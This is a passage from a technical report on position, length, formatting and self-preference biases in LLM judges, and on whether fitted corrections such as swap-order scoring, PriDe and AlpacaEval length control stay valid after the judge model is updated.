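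| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.5 points | 7.4% → 4.1% | 14.6% → 8.5% |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.4 | 5.3 → 8.3 points | 7.8% → 11.4% | 18.1% → 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5.4 mini | 4.7 → 1.3 points | 12.7% → 13.7% | 38.0% → 19.6% |

The same update can reduce position bias on one kind of task and increase it on another. On JudgeBench, the newer judge flips less often in every row. On MT-Bench, only Sonnet improved, and GPT-5.4 flips more often than GPT-4.1. A plausible reason is that the newer models are better at telling which answer to a maths or coding question is correct, so the order of the answers affects their verdicts less there, while choosing between MT-Bench answers is more a matter of taste.

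The net preference and the MT-Bench flip rate moved in opposite directions for both Sonnet and the mini models, so a team's conclusion about the update would depend on which of the two it tracks. For the GPT-5.4 figures, Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning that newer models can do before they answer, and a judge that reasons first might behave differently.

The trend is clearer over a longer span. Lukassen and colleagues found that, after subtracting chance, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for five judges from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5). The prompts were the same, but some settings differed because several of the new models don't accept a temperature and two always reason before they answer. The comparison skips about two years of releases,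 so a team can't use it to predict the effect of its next update.

At least one kind of language model judge still has position bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, most of them language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All eight had a position bias, of 8 to 24 verdicts per 100. Perplexity Decider scored 8 and Clef 14, while Qwen3.8-27B, the model both build on, scored 6 as an ordinary judge. The ordinary judges of 2026 cost about 37 times as much as typed decision models, but a team that switches to save money may bring back a bias that its previous judge had mostly lost.

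Position bias can differ between models in direction as well as size. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o favoured the first answer in these tests. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favours the second answer when it compares summaries. Of 908 comparisons in which its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second answer in both orders in 794 and the first answer in both orders in one.

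*BayesJudge* estimates a position parameter for each judge, where negative values mean a preference for the second answer. The estimates were −2.35 for Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A team that kept using the Haiku 4.5 value after moving to Haiku 5.5 could be correcting for a bias that is no longer there, because Haiku 5.5 had almost no net preference in tests by Lukassen and colleagues. The two studies used different pairs, so they suggest this risk but don't measure it.

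### Length bias depends on where the extra words come from

Norman and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on any of their 21 judges, while Soumik found clear effects in three of five. Both studies tested Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest preference for long answers in Soumik's study (+0.44) and one of the smallest length effects in Norman and colleagues' study (0.0011).

These numbers measure different things. Soumik's score comes from short answers that a model expanded without adding facts. Norman and colleagues used unedited chatbot answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The largest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o mini.

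Naturally longer answers also differ in other ways, since they may explain more or may ramble. If a judge favours length but the longer answers in the set are worse, the two effects can cancel out. Separating them requires knowing how human verdicts on the same pairs vary with length. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, but they limit this conclusion to their own prompt and measure.

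Soumik tried to separate length from quality with 25 further pairs, in which a complete answer of about 485 words competed with a version cut to about 182. All five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4, with its score of −0.12 on expanded answers, therefore doesn't dislike long answers in general. It penalises filler and still rewards completeness. (One passage in Soumik's paper describes a preference for concise answers across all five models. The figures here come from its length-aware analysis, which contradicts that passage.)

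In a third kind of test, Yang, Hou and Yang added the same harmless string of padding to answers. Their bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases. As with position bias, the gap is between models of very different ability, and the MiniMax releases hardly differ from one another. A stock string is also probably easier to recognise as filler than an expansion written for each answer, so a low score here doesn't rule out the kind of bias Soumik measured.

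The prompt can change the result even when the judge and the pairs stay the same. GPT-4o's score on Soumik's expanded answers was −0.04 with a minimal prompt and +0.26 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. A team that rewrites its prompt to suit a new judge is therefore changing both the judge and the prompt, and either change could make a stored length coefficient wrong.

Lukassen and colleagues again provide the clearest evidence of change over time, because they padded the better answer as well as the worse one. They used 500 pairs of answers in which both were meant to be correct but one was clearer. The table shows the change in the padded answer's share of verdicts, in percentage points.

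| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chooses an answer more often when it is padded, whether it is the better or the worse one, while all five 2026 judges choose it less often. The usual test pads only the worse answer and would have missed this reversal, because the newer judges already rejected that answer at least 94% of the time, which left almost no room for a penalty to show. A team that kept using that test would have seen the old bias disappear and wrongly concluded that its new judge had no length bias.

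Whether the penalty is a bias is debatable. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, but the better answer in each pair was better mainly because it was clearer, and redundant sentences make it less clear. Human verdicts on the padded pairs would help settle the question, but Lukassen and colleagues did not collect any.

For a length correction, the change of sign matters more than the label, because a coefficient fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rewarded length, would add to the penalty that GPT-6.1 Sol already imposes. The same problem arises in the hypothetical move from Llama 3.3-70B to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody has tried this one either. The table can't show at which release the sign changed, but GPT-4o's small effects suggest that the reward had mostly gone by May 2024.

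### Self-preference changes along with the judge's own answers

Self-preference is harder to compare between releases than position or length bias, because an update changes both how the judge grades and how good its own answers are. If a new model picks its own answers more often than the old one did, it may have become more biased, or its answers may have improved.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two with a simple model. The probability that a judge prefers its own answer to a rival's is

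P = σ(δ + b)

where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would give σ(δ). The measure of self-preference is the gap between the two, averaged over many questions. In practice, Chen and colleagues use the combined verdict of three other language models in place of the unbiased judge. This panel agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 comparisons, so it is a rough substitute.

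Adjusting for the panel's verdicts can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whereas Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did.

The formula also implies that a stored offset can become wrong even if b stays the same. Suppose b is 0.4. If the judge's answers are as good as its rival's, the bias raises its win rate from 50% to about 60%. If an update improves its answers so much that it should win 92% of the time, the same bias adds only about 2 points. A team that kept subtracting 10 points would then underrate the model by about 8.

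Chen and colleagues compare models at different training stages and sizes rather than successive releases. Llama-3.1-8B overrated itself by 25.6 points before instruction training and by 0.2 points afterwards. Qwen2.5-Instruct overrated itself by 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 2.1 points at 14 billion.

Their closest match to an update is a set of three models that all derive from Qwen2.5-32B:

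| Judge | Own win rate, by its own verdicts | Own win rate, by the panel's verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 points |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 points |

QwQ-32B looks the least biased, but it wins so often that there is little room for bias to show. Treating all questions as equally close and solving the formula for b gives about 0.11 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, which is hardly a difference. With 500 questions, chance could explain much of all three gaps.

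Other studies confirm that the judge's ability distorts measurements of self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with verifiable answers and finds that stronger models favour themselves more, though much of this preference is justified because their answers are better. Harmful self-preference, where the judge chooses its own wrong answer, persists mainly on tasks where the judge performs poorly. Chen and colleagues subtract the justified preference, so their finding that larger models are less biased is consistent with this result.

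*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much apparent self-preference is just poor judging. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it, so the study uses models of similar ability as a baseline. On the MATH500 maths problems, correcting for this baseline removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, 7 of 11 models still had a significant preference for their own answers. The correction also changed the judges' ranking. In code generation, Qwen2.5-72B went from third-least biased to most biased.

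An own-family offset estimated without such a baseline could therefore become inaccurate simply because the new judge is more competent. But this is an inference from comparisons between different models. No published study appears to have measured self-preference in the same judge before and after an update.

### Nobody seems to have tested an old correction on a new judge

Researchers could easily test directly whether a correction still works on a new release. They would have the old and new releases judge the same human-labelled outputs, fit a correction to the old release, and apply it unchanged to the new one. They would then compare the resulting error with the new release's error when it is uncorrected and when it has a newly fitted correction. No published study appears to have done this for length, self-preference or error rates.

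Zhang and Yang come close to testing whether an old correction works on a new judge, but they fitted their conversion formula to scores from both versions. Their results therefore show how well an adjustment can work when it is fitted using the new judge's scores.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) tests whether a stored calibration transfers to new candidates, but not whether it transfers to a new judge. Even moderate differences in the judge's error rates between candidates distorted accuracy estimates, and they distorted comparisons between candidates more. Updating the judge could also change its error rates, so similar distortion is likely, but its size is unknown.

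The missing test of whether a correction fitted to one release still works on the next may not need many new judge calls. Zhang and Yang have released all 14,882 of their judge calls, with the raw outputs. Norman and colleagues plan to publish about 541,000 individual judgments, including verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 on the same human-labelled MT-Bench pairs. Anyone could then fit a length coefficient to Sonnet 4's verdicts and test it on Sonnet 4.6's.

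## Position bias: asking in both orders

Asking the judge in both orders still works as a correction for position bias after the judge is updated. The method doesn't rely on earlier measurements of the judge, so a team can use it from the first day of a new release. The win and tie rates it produces can still change, though.

### The procedure and two ways to score it

Suppose a team calls the judge twice to compare candidates A and B on one question, with A's answer first in one call and second in the other. The judge replies with a position, so the team has to translate each reply back into a candidate. A reply of "first" means A in the first call and B in the second.

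The prompt's labels should stay in place when the answers swap positions. A judge can favour a label as well as a position, as Claude-v1 did with "Assistant A". If each answer kept its label in both calls, the swap would not cancel that preference.

The team then needs a rule for scoring the two calls. Under the strict rule, which Zheng and colleagues used, a candidate wins only if it wins both calls. The team can instead average the two calls, giving one point for a win and half a point for a verdict of "equal".

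| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Strict rule | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A wins | 1 |
| A | B | Tie | 0.5 |
| A | Equal | Tie | 0.75 |
| Equal | Equal | Tie | 0.5 |

More ties after an update could therefore mean that the new judge follows position more, or just that it calls more answers equal. Judges differ a lot in how often they call answers equal. When *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* offered an "equal" option, GPT-5 mini chose it in 26% of calls under one prompt layout, and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never did. The option also changed how GPT-5 mini was inconsistent. It picked the same position in both orders on 27% of pairs without the option and on 13% with it, but on another 26% it now answered "equal" in only one order. Teams should save both raw verdicts, because these differences are lost if they record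 only a "tie".

Asking a judge twice in the same order doesn't show whether position affects its verdicts. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but still changed 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped.

### Why the bias cancels

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, combine verdicts from many judges with a small number of human comparisons. Their model of position bias uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which are zero for an even chance and positive for anything likelier. For one pair, the log-odds that the judge picks A are

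d + b when A comes first, and d − b when A comes second.

Here d is the judge's preference for A's answer over B's, and b is how much the judge favours the first position (negative if it favours the second). The average of the log-odds from the two orders is d, whatever b is, so the team doesn't need to estimate b, even for a new judge with a different b. The judge's other biases remain in d, and an update may change those too.

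Averaging log-odds requires probabilities, but many judges return only a verdict. Averaging verdicts amounts to averaging probabilities, which removes b only approximately. The table compares an old judge (b = 1.0) with a new one (b = 0.2). Both have d = 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.599 without position bias. The last three rows apply the strict rule and assume that the two verdicts are independent.

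| | Old judge, b = 1.0 | New judge, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A when first | 0.802 | 0.646 |
| Probability of A when second | 0.354 | 0.550 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.578 | 0.598 |
| A wins both calls | 28.4% | 35.5% |
| B wins both calls | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| Tie | 58.8% | 48.5% |

Cai and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities pulls the result towards 0.5 whenever b isn't zero, but never changes which answer is ahead. In this example, averaging keeps about 79% of the true margin over 0.5 for the old judge and 99% for the new one.

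That guarantee covers only a single pair, so a ranking over many questions can still change. The pull towards 0.5 is proportionally stronger on close pairs than on lopsided ones, so a biased judge gives close wins too little weight. Suppose A wins narrowly (d = 0.4) on 83 questions and loses heavily (d = −3) on 17. If an update lowers b from 1.0 to 0.2, A's average score rises from 49.2% to 50.4%, which puts A ahead even though d is the same on every question. This can happen only when the overall scores are very close.

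### Tie rates move more than averages

Under the strict rule, the same update cuts ties from about 59% to 49% and raises A's win rate by 7 points. A team that reports only wins might think A had improved, although B's wins rose too.

Counting each tie as half a win gives the average probabilities again, 57.8% and 59.8%. Leaving ties out gives A 69.0% of the decided comparisons under both judges. The odds of A winning both calls rather than B are e^(d+b) × e^(d−b) = e^(2d), so b cancels out. The 69.0% overstates the judge's preference, but taking the square root of these odds gives the correct odds, e^d. This works exactly only when every comparison has the same d. In a mixed set, b also affects which pairs end in a tie and are left out.

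The independence assumption makes the strict rule look better. A judge that always gives its likelier verdict would produce a tie every time with b = 1.0, because its log-odds are +1.4 in one order and −0.6 in the other. With b = 0.2, both are positive, so A would win every time. Such a judge produces ties on all the pairs where its position bias is stronger than its preference between the answers, and only on those pairs.

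Real judges can differ more than those in the example. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 76% of the pairs for Llama 3 8B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strict rule would therefore decide at most 24% of the pairs with Llama and at most 75% with Gemini.

### Correcting a single order with a stored estimate

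Asking in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Some methods avoid most of the extra judgments by estimating the judge's position bias on a sample, then correcting for it in verdicts collected in only one order.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a correction called PriDe for exam questions with lettered options. For a small share of the questions, such as 5%, PriDe rotates the options so that each one appears once under each letter, then averages each letter's log-probability over the rotations. Averaging cancels out the content of the options and leaves the model's bias toward each letter, called the prior. For each remaining question, PriDe calls the model once, divides each letter's probability by its prior and rescales the results to sum to one. It needs no human labels.

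With two answers, this means estimating b from a few swapped pairs and subtracting it from the log-odds of the rest. Swapping 50 of a thousand pairs takes 1,050 calls, compared with 2,000 for swapping them all. But b is now a stored parameter, so it can be wrong after the judge is updated. Suppose a team keeps the old judge's b of 1.0 after moving to the new judge in the table. When A comes first, the corrected log-odds are 0.4 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.4, which gives A a probability of 40% and wrongly favors B. The right probability is 60%, and without any correction it would have been 65%.

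The value of b can differ widely between judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted a position term of +1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Between equally good answers, that Gemini judge would choose the first about 21% of the time. Subtracting Qwen's value would lower this to 8%, further from the unbiased 50%. These models come from different companies, so most updates should cause smaller changes, but models in the same family don't necessarily have similar priors. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent pattern among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data.

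The same team tested whether a prior estimated in one subject area works in another when the model stays the same. The prior transferred reasonably well, with a slight loss of accuracy between distant subjects, and they recommend estimating it again when the subject changes. They also found that samples of 2% to 20% of the questions gave stable priors. Estimating the prior again after a judge update therefore takes little compute, and there is little reason to risk reusing the old one. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which uses PriDe as a baseline, estimates the prior separately for each dataset.

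The prior also depends on how the answers are labeled. On one exam benchmark, removing the option letters reduced GPT-3.5's imbalance between options from 5.5 to 1.0, while shuffling them left it at 5.1. Much of the apparent position bias was a preference for certain letters, so a team that relabels the answers in its prompt needs a new prior even if the judge stays the same.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) objected in *CalibraEval* that a judge's bias may not be a simple multiplier that division can undo. Their method learns a rising curve that converts the judge's observed probability into a corrected one. Each pair in the estimation sample takes three calls: one in the original order, one with the answers swapped along with their labels, and one with the answers swapped but the labels left in place. The method chooses the curve that makes the corrected verdicts agree as closely as possible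 across the three calls. An extra term keeps the curve from converting every probability to 0.5.

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used every test pair for estimation, which takes three calls per pair, compared with two for a plain swap. With GPT-3.5, however, using only 10% of the pairs for estimation gave more than 85% of the full improvement. On one of their test sets, which has 2,985 pairs, a 10% sample would take about 3,600 calls in total, compared with 5,970 for a plain swap.

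An update can also remove the reason for such a correction. CalibraEval raised GPT-3.5's agreement with itself across swaps from 0.41 to 0.46 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It raised GPT-4o's agreement only from 0.781 to 0.785, and PriDe lowered it to 0.775. Both methods also need the judge's probabilities. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues had to approximate GPT-3.5's by sampling 100 answers per question, which would cost a judging team far more than a second call with the order swapped. GPT-6 Astra presents the same problem because it returns no log probabilities.

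### When one value of b is not enough

A stored prior assumes that b is roughly the same for every pair. Swapping the order compares two verdicts on the same pair, so b only has to stay the same between those two.

Even for a single judge, b can change sign with the prompt layout. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* placed the source article either before or after the two summaries. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. With the article last, it chose the first in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second on about 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A prior from one layout could therefore make the bias worse in the other.

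*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which position bias was strongest between answers of similar quality. A constant b predicts the same pattern in flip rates, so this finding doesn't establish that b varies with the quality gap. With b = 1.0, two independent verdicts disagree 59% of the time when d = 0.4 and only 13% of the time when d = 3. Researchers would have to compare log-odds to show that b varies.

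A single b can still be good enough for ranking candidates, because ranking averages out errors that would remain in individual verdicts. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose b varied from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, but fitted only one value per judge. The rank correlation with the true human ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93, still better than the 0.89 from the human comparisons alone.

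The swap itself fails when the first position helps one answer more than the other. Suppose coming first adds 1.0 to the log-odds of a long answer but only 0.2 to those of a short one. Averaging the log-odds across the two orders then favors the long answer by 0.4 too much, and we can't tell this error from a real preference using the two verdicts alone. An update that changed the imbalance would look like a change in d. The formula excludes this case because it assumes a single b per pair.

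Swapping the answers also doesn't correct for bias from the order of other parts of the prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores can bias a judge. This order stays the same in both calls.

### Whether a team can drop the second call

Asking in both orders can still be useful with recent judges, even though order changed only 1 to 6 verdicts per 100 for five judges from 2026 in tests by Lukassen and colleagues. Other recent judges flip more often, and a small average can hide strong effects on individual questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini mostly preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with no overall bias, and GPT-4o mini did so on 21. But 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant position effect for both judges.

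Swapping the order of only the pairs that look alike wouldn't be a safe way to reduce the number of queries either. In the study of summaries, the pairs on which judges chose by position were barely more similar in meaning than the others (0.876 against 0.868 on a scale where 1 is identical).

The greater danger is a later update that brings the bias back. Suppose a team always shows its own system first, and the judge has d = 0.4 and b = 0.2. The system wins 65% of comparisons. If the next judge has b = 1.0, the system wins 80%, and the team sees a false 15-point improvement. With both orders, the average would have slipped from 60% to 58%, and the team could have identified the cause from the extra flips. Verdicts from one fixed order between two candidates depend only on the sum d + b, so no later analysis can separate the two. If the provider has retired the judge by then, the team can't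 run the other order.

Random order is a much safer way to avoid the second call. The expected score is the same as with both orders, so a returning bias mostly adds noise instead of favouring one candidate. The team can also detect the bias by comparing the verdicts in which its system came first with those in which it came second. It could also judge a random sample of pairs in both orders. With 200 pairs, a flip rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a rise to 15% would stand out. Random order doesn't help teams that act on individual verdicts, for example to choose which of two answers to train a model on, so they still need both calls.

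## Length bias: subtracting the effect of length

A team can cancel position bias by showing the judge the same two answers in the opposite order, but it can't change an answer's length without changing the answer itself. Most post-hoc corrections for length bias therefore rely on a fitted length coefficient, which can go out of date.

### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known length correction was made for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a candidate's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the candidate's answer is better, and the candidate's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Candidates could raise their win rate just by writing longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if the candidate's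 answers were as long as the baseline's.

They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With the baseline held constant, the log-odds that the judge prefers the candidate's answer to instruction x are

θ + φ · tanh(L) + ψ · γₓ

Here θ is the candidate's overall advantage over the baseline in the judge's verdicts. L is the difference in length between the two answers, measured in standard deviations of that difference, and φ is how much length counts. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In it, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ is how strongly the candidate's results depend on that difficulty. Tanh flattens as L grows, from 0.76 at one standard deviation to 0.96 at two, so making a long answer even longer has little further effect.

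Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by keeping the fitted θ, ψ and γ, setting the length term to zero, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions. For example, suppose a candidate's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with θ = −0.3 and φ = 0.8. Ignoring difficulty, the length term is 0.61, so the raw log-odds are −0.3 + 0.61 = 0.31, a win rate of 58%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.3 and the win rate is 43%, so the candidate goes from winning to losing. The 43% is a prediction, because none of the judged pairs had answers of equal length.

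### What AlpacaEval keeps from the old judge

A judge update affects the terms of the regression differently, because they come from different data.

| Term | Source | After a judge update |
|---|---|---|
| θ, φ, ψ | The judge's verdicts on one candidate | A fit to new verdicts gives new values |
| γ, one value per instruction | The judge's verdicts on all candidates, fitted once | Keeps the old judge's values unless somebody refits it |
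| L | The lengths of the answers | Unaffected |

Dubois and colleagues first estimated γ from all of the more than 120 candidates together, then held it fixed and fitted the other three terms separately for each candidate. This way, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others. They acknowledged that refitting γ would improve the estimates, but didn't think it was worth updating the whole leaderboard each time.

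AlpacaEval therefore has no single length coefficient for everyone. If a team follows the published procedure with a new judge, it estimates φ from the new judge's verdicts. Only γ carries over from the old judge, and that is probably less dangerous. If the old difficulties don't predict the new judge's verdicts, the fit will push ψ towards zero and the estimates will become less precise. It would be worse if the errors in γ happened to correlate with length, because φ would then absorb some of them. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

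A team could still easily use an outdated φ, because the project saves the fitted values. Under the instructions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, contributors submit the candidate's outputs, the judge's verdicts and the length-control weights. The outputs can be reused with any judge, but the weights were fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on that candidate. A team that combined them with another model's verdicts would subtract GPT-4 Turbo's length bias instead of that model's.

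### Results with the judge of 2024

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling candidates to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, then comparing their win rates.

| Candidate | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
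| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |

The correction almost removed the effect for Mixtral but left much of it for Claude 2.1. On the leaderboard, it mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places.

In the main result, the correlation with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain the improvement.

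In another test from the same year, length still mattered after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to write to a requested length, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length requested. The paper proposes putting a length limit in the instruction. This has an advantage when the judge changes, because a program can check the limit and no coefficient has to be fitted to the judge.

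### AlpacaEval's judge has been switched off

AlpacaEval's documentation still lists GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, identifies the snapshot as gpt-4-1106-preview and doesn't support length control for AlpacaEval. OpenAI shut this snapshot down on 26 March 2026. A later notice lists it for shutdown again on 23 October, but a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it was already unavailable. OpenAI first recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements, and GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

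The official leaderboard hasn't changed since 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*. Anyone who wants to add a current model has to choose another judge, and the new entry would not be comparable with the old ones. Refitting φ for the new entry wouldn't solve this, because it would remove only the effect of length, and the two judges could still differ in every other way.

AlpacaEval changed its judge once, in January 2024, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. It added length control two months later, so there was no earlier length coefficient to refit or carry over. According to Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers also shortened the judge's reply to a single token and began using log probabilities to turn each verdict into a probability. These two changes reduced the judge's length bias, which surprised the maintainers.

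This matters when choosing a successor. GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities, so a team that chose it would have to go back to plain wins and losses. The regression works with those too, but the length bias might grow again for reasons mostly unrelated to the new model's preferences.

Dubois and colleagues came closest to testing a judge replacement under length control when they had Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge five of the leaderboard's models. The five models stayed in the same order, but their scores changed considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. Dubois and colleagues didn't publish the length coefficients for the other two judges, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to length.

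### Style control adds formatting

In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended the idea from length to formatting. They wanted to know why GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and Claude so low. Chatbot Arena uses a Bradley-Terry model, in which each model has a strength β and the log-odds that A beats B are β_A − β_B. Style control adds a term for each difference in style:

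β_A − β_B + c₁ · (length) + c₂ · (headers) + c₃ · (bold text) + c₄ · (lists)

The ranking by β changed once the regression accounted for style. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, the coefficients c₁ to c₄ are the same for all models.

On Chatbot Arena, these coefficients describe human voters, so a judge update can't make them outdated. Arena-Hard-Auto applies the same method to an AI judge. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* describes the first version, in which GPT-4 Turbo compared answers to 500 difficult user queries with those of a baseline model, a 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI has retired both models. The baseline's saved answers are still usable, but the style coefficients describe a judge that is no longer available.

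No one appears to have published a comparison of the Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval coefficients before and after a change of judge. Such a comparison would be especially useful for formatting, because the largest bias in Soumik's tests was a preference for markdown, which varied far more between judges than position bias did. An outdated formatting coefficient could easily distort scores more than an outdated length coefficient.

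A team that refits should refit all the style coefficients together. Longer answers usually contain more lists and headers, so each coefficient depends on which others are in the regression. If the team updates the length coefficient c₁ but keeps the old c₂ to c₄, c₁ will partly make up for their errors. A change in how the new judge responds to formatting may then look like a length bias.

### What a stale coefficient does

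The table shows the probability that the longer of two equally good answers wins when it is longer by one standard deviation. This probability should be 50%. The old judge had a length coefficient of 0.8, so the correction subtracts 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61 from the log-odds of the longer answer.

| New judge's coefficient | No correction | Old coefficient (0.8) | Refitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
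| 0.8 (unchanged) | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| 0 (ignores length) | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| −0.4 (prefers short answers) | 42% | 29% | 50% |

If the new judge ignores length, its verdicts need no correction, and the old coefficient turns a true 50% into 35%. If it prefers short answers, the correction penalizes long answers a second time. This last row is plausible, because the five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested all chose an answer less often when it was padded.

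In general, a stale correction leaves an error of (φ_new − φ_old) · tanh(L) in the log-odds, while dropping the correction leaves an error of φ_new · tanh(L). If the old coefficient was positive, keeping the correction is therefore better than dropping it only when the new coefficient is more than half the old one. A team that can't refit right away, and has reason to think the new judge is much less affected by length, should probably report raw win rates until it can.

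The tanh limits the error from using an old coefficient. However long the answer, a coefficient of 0.8 can subtract at most 0.8 from the log-odds, which would lower a score of 50% to 31%. But the error doesn't average out over more questions, because it always lowers the score of the candidate that writes more. If the new judge ignores length, a candidate that matches the baseline in both quality and length would score 50%, while one that matches it in quality but writes longer answers would score 35%. These results come from the formula, not from tests with real verdicts.

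### Refitting needs no human labels

A team can avoid all of these errors by refitting the regression, and the data are easy to get. The fit needs only the new judge's verdicts and the lengths of the answers, not human labels. AlpacaEval's correction was checked against Chatbot Arena's human votes but not fitted to them. If a team has saved its candidates' outputs, it can have the new judge compare them again and fit new coefficients. The number of judge calls depends on how much of the leaderboard the team wants to restore.

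AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are enough for a usable estimate of φ for a single candidate. If verdicts are win-or-loss, the answers are similar, and the candidate's lengths vary evenly around the baseline's, the margin of error is about 0.2, which is small enough to easily distinguish 0.8 from 0. With only 100 verdicts, the margin is about 0.6, and the team might do better to pool several candidates.

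Another option is a length-balanced win rate, which needs no coefficient. The team averages the judge's verdicts separately over the questions where the candidate's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then takes the mean of the two averages. If the judge favours longer answers, the candidate gains in one group and loses in the other, so much of the bias cancels, whatever its size. Asking the judge in both orders reduces position bias in a similar way.

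But it is less reliable than the swap, because the two groups contain different questions, and one group will have few questions if the candidate nearly always writes more than the baseline. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, it had a slightly lower correlation with Chatbot Arena than length control did (0.95 against 0.98) and was much easier to manipulate.

### Length and quality in the same coefficient

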